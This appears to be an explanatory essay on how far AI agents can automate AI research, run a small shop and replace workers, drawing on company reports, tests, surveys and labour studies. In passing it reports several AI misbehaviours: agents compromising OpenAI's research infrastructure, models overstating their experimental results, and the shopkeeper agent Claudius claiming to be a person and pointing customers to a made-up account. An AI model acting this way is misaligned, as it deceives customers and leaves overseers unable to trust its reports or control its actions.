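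People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In September, high-level planning was only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Some of this division of labour is deliberate. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, so it might keep people in charge of releases even if a model could make those decisions well. But OpenAI hopes to have that researcher by March 2028, so it would be unlikely to let people keep choosing everyday experiments if its agents already chose better ones.

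In July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the share of computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. Such restrictions can delay particular experiments, but these were too brief to explain why people still direct the research.

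Anthropic's experience suggests that checking agents' work has become the main limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees were each producing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical knowledge.

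As with the insurer's forms, this burden exists partly because the agents can't pick out their own doubtful work. An agent can also spend hours on something that nobody uses, so the six-to-one ratio doesn't show that agents do six sevenths of the work.

### Two tests of whether agents can do research alone

In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described Epoch AI's test of one ability that an automated researcher would need. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

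The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have raised it to 51.5. The models' reports also overstated their results, so a laboratory relying on them would have had to repeat the experiments.

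This is a demanding standard, because Epoch chose a human method that was already known to work. Many researchers who tried to invent such a method would also fail. To compare the models with ordinary researchers, Epoch would have to give both the same question and budget. Even so, 15 percent is a poor result for systems whose developers hope to automate research, and neither regulation nor office habits can explain it.

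Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a broader test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when data have changed too much for a model's predictions to be trusted. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for using the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

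Both authors rejected the agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and prepared complete manuscripts. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this before the test had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

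Their research judgement was worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when the first results were weak. The second agent then concluded from a few failed signals that no signal of that kind could work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

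The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text rather than changing the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reviewing research may be easier for models than doing it. They can't be sure, because the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and a reviewer that rejected all papers regardless of quality would have done the same.

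Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, were already known for expecting slow progress. But Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, where nearly all the same failures appeared. The agents also exceeded the conference's page limit, a failure that doesn't depend on the graders' preferences.

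The results fit how OpenAI's researchers work. Agents can do much of the work once someone has chosen a sensible experiment, while people choose the experiments and interpret the results. Models have improved since these tests, so agents may now be better at these tasks. But if agents could do a researcher's whole job, AI companies would have very little reason to keep using people for it.

### A shop whose owner wanted a machine to run it

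Running a small shop is a more ordinary job than research, and a much simpler one. In 2025 Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as filling the fridge.

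Anthropic's first report, from June 2025, describes about a month of trading by Claudius, which ran on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items. But it turned down an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Employees talked it into many discounts. It also claimed to be a person and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer. The business began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

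In a second phase, described that December, newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive and a third to design merchandise, and opened branches in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The chief executive agent was less useful, because it approved lenient treatment of customers far more often than it refused.

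The shop was still easy to exploit. Claudius was ready to sign a contract for future onion deliveries until someone pointed out that American law forbids trading in onion futures. It also offered a security job at less than California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

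The owner wanted the machine to succeed, so a reluctant employer doesn't explain these losses. Claudius mainly lacked the ability to refuse persuasive customers and keep to its goal of making money. Its customers were more difficult than most, since many were AI researchers or journalists who enjoyed tricking it. The models are also at least a year old, and current ones might well run the same shop at a profit. Between phases, a better scaffold fixed some of the problems without a new kind of model, which is a reason not to conclude too much from one failure.

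### How many ordinary employers use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same as before.

Other surveys show much higher use. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* cites a 2024 McKinsey report in which 71 percent of organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one part of the business. McKinsey's respondents mostly come from larger companies, while the Census Bureau's sample includes many tiny ones, such as two-person building firms.

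The wording of survey questions also affects the reported rate of AI use. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the reported share rose from roughly 10 percent to roughly 17 percent. An estate agent who used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

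Low use is consistent with the capability, friction and cost views. Three accountancy firms might all prepare their clients' tax returns by hand for different reasons. The first tried a model and found too many mistakes. The second has a model that works, but its insurer won't cover the returns. The third has so few clients that setting up the software would cost more than it saved. All three would give the same answer in the survey. Profit figures are ambiguous too, since a firm might see no gain because the model is weak, because its staff have not yet reorganised their work, or because competition has forced it to pass the savings on to customers.

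Comparing groups that use the same product is more informative. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Almost everyone at OpenAI used it, but use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Because the product was the same, its abilities can't fully explain the difference. By June 2026 the median member of OpenAI's legal staff was generating 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, which suggests that agents are useful well beyond programming.

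This is better evidence of a capability overhang than token counts alone, because it compares whole workplaces. But OpenAI's employees are unusually comfortable with software, can ask the people who built the tool for help, and work for a company that wants the tool to succeed. Friction probably explains a good part of the difference, and the suitability of the work explains some of the rest. Use outside OpenAI is catching up, since the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

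### Why firms say they don't use AI

In early 2024 the Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI for their reasons. The most common was that AI was not applicable to their business, as Bonney and colleagues reported in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024). Most people would expect this answer from a roofing company, because no AI model can lay tiles. The most common answer therefore appears to support the capability view.

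But "not applicable" can mean different things. The roofer may mean that AI cannot repair a roof, or may never have considered using it to write quotations. If the owner has a model that would write good quotations but hasn't thought of trying it, the obstacle is friction. The answer also doesn't show whether a machine that could repair roofs would find buyers, though it probably would.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks a narrower group, firms that have considered using AI but do not use it. The reasons they can choose from include high costs, a lack of expertise, incompatible equipment, poor data, privacy, unclear legal consequences and AI not being useful to the firm. The most common answer has been a lack of relevant expertise. This group leaves out most roofing firms, since a firm that thinks AI has nothing to do with its work is unlikely to have considered it.

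The two surveys are therefore compatible. Most non-users in the American survey saw no use for AI, while the European firms that did see a possible use had trouble putting it into practice. Each common reason fits one view better than the others, but it could have another cause.

| Reason for not using AI | View it most readily supports | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | Capability | The owner does not know what current models can do |
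| Inaccurate output | Capability | The firm tried an old model or gave it the wrong files |
| Too expensive | Cost | The firm has to pay for adaptation because the model generalises poorly |
| Lack of expertise | Friction | The model is too hard to use without an expert |
| Legal or privacy worries | Friction | The model makes mistakes that could lead to a lawsuit |

"Lack of expertise" shows why the classification is difficult. If a firm needs an expert to explain the work to the model again and again, that is a sign that the model lacks ability, like the insurer's spending on examples and training. If a two-day course for the staff would be enough, the lack of expertise is much weaker evidence of this, since people also need training to use a new accounting program.

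A better survey would record what firms tried to automate, which model they used and when, whether the result was good enough, and what would have changed their decision.

### Observed use and theoretical exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared the tasks people use Claude for with the tasks models could in theory do, rather than asking firms for their reasons. They took a US government list of the tasks in each occupation and checked which ones appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude to count. They gave more weight to tasks people handed over completely than to tasks they only got help with.

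In computing and mathematical occupations, models could in theory do 94 percent of the tasks, but observed use covered 33 percent. Many readers might take the 61-point gap as a measure of friction in adoption, or of how much automation is still to come.

The 94 percent figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it comes from ratings, and nobody gave the tasks to a model to see whether it could do them. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania published the ratings in 2023. People and GPT-4 read a short description of each task and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needed without lowering the quality. A task got a full mark if they judged that a model could do this alone, half a mark if they judged that it would need extra software, and no mark otherwise.

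The measure counts a job as fully exposed if a model would halve the time for every task in it, even though workers would still have to put in half their original hours. Low observed use could therefore be consistent with models that help a great deal but replace nobody. The raters also had to imagine extra software that often did not exist, and where nobody has built the software, low use doesn't show that firms are slow to adopt it.

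The ratings could also be too low for some tasks. The raters had the models of 2023 in mind, and agents can now work for hours and operate ordinary computer programs. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97 percent of the tasks people brought to Claude had been rated feasible, which supports the ratings somewhat. But if the raters marked nearly all computer work as feasible, we would expect most chatbot use to be rated feasible anyway.

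The measure of observed use covers only Claude, so it may undercount tasks that people usually take to ChatGPT or Gemini. It also doesn't show whether people who asked for help got a usable answer. And a fixed list of tasks can miss how jobs are changing. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 ChatGPT messages and excluded general activities such as summarising. Of the remaining work messages, 43.5 percent were about tasks that normally belong to another occupation. Among customer-service staff the share was 77 percent.

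If a salesperson uses an AI model to analyse data that once went to an analyst, the analyst's job may shrink even if the analyst never uses AI. Comparing observed AI use with each occupation's own task list could miss this. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), OpenAI's study of 921 occupations, warns against treating exposure as a forecast of job losses.

The comparison is most useful for finding tasks worth testing. If a task is rated as one that models could do, but hardly anyone uses them for it, researchers can try it on a current model. A failure would show that the rating was wrong, but if the model succeeds, the low use is likely due to cost or other obstacles to adoption.

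### Freelance work, where a client can stop hiring overnight

A client on the freelance marketplace Upwork who no longer needs a translator can just not post the job, without having to dismiss anyone. "There is little friction in this marketplace," says Xiang Hui, an economist who has studied it, in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). If a machine can do a freelancer's work well and cheaply, the effect should appear on Upwork sooner than in an office.

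Hui and his co-authors found that within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers in writing and similar fields were getting about 2 percent fewer jobs a month than those in fields less exposed to AI, and earning about 5 percent less. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that the most successful freelancers suffered the largest declines.

A longer study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers until March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, while their posted hourly rate became more predictive. Clients seem to see freelancers as more interchangeable, perhaps because AI helps weaker writers produce much the same article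 as stronger ones. Clients may therefore be responding to AI that assists people as well as to AI that replaces them.

Demand for freelancers has fallen most at the cheap end of the market. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. It also cites counts by the data company Vollna, which found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025. Postings fell by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market.

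AI may not have caused all of this decline. Translation postings fell less than IT and networking postings, even though language models are very good at translation. A drop across almost the whole market could also reflect a weak economy or clients moving to other sites. Entry-level postings fell by about 13 percent relative to the market as a whole, which is a better measure of any effect specific to beginners than the full 29.3 percent drop.

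*Work at the Frontier*, a study OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that clients increasingly ask for AI in their projects, often combined with other skills. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the details. Postings that involved AI had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than others in the same line of work and the same month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

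The projects were therefore larger but paid only slightly more per hour. An hourly contract with 41 percent more hours at a 1.5 percent higher rate would cost the client about 43 percent more, fairly close to the difference in fixed budgets. These associations don't show that AI made the projects larger, because clients with large, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI. OpenAI and Upwork would also benefit if people believed that AI creates freelance work.

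Even so, the study is useful evidence of what models can do. Clients who post these projects know about AI and don't have to hire a person. If a model could complete a whole project for a few dollars, many of them would presumably use it. They still hire people, which is consistent with models' low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

Falling demand for freelancers is weaker evidence that machines match them. A café owner might pay $200 for a good poster but accept a mediocre one that is free. The designer then loses the job even though the machine did worse work. The lost orders show that the machine's work was good enough for the price, a lower standard than judges apply on the Remote Labor Index.

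### Hiring in exposed jobs

Payroll records might show whether AI is replacing people in ordinary jobs, but the studies disagree. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where they use it as a helper.

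*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked official records of pay and hours to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, Massenkoff and McCrory found no general rise in unemployment in occupations where people use AI heavily, but people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in them, a result that was only just statistically significant.

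*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment-insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also entering these occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates. Both changes began before ChatGPT's release, so it can't have started them. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology firms that had hired very quickly during the pandemic then cut back.

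Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have a partial answer, because they compared workers within the same firm. That comparison would remove the effect of higher interest rates if they made a firm hire fewer people of every kind, but it would not correct for a firm having hired too many junior programmers in particular. The earlier decline therefore weakens the case that AI was the cause, though AI may still have made the decline worse later. Most of these data also predate the sharp improvement in coding agents in late 2025, so they provide little evidence about the effect of current models.

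Junior roles now make up a smaller share of technical hiring at Anthropic, where AI agents are in constant use. Wilmers and colleagues note that this happened as the hours agents worked grew rapidly, and it may be an early sign of what other firms will do. But a company can need fewer beginners without having a machine that does a beginner's job, just as a shop can need fewer cashiers after installing self-checkout kiosks.
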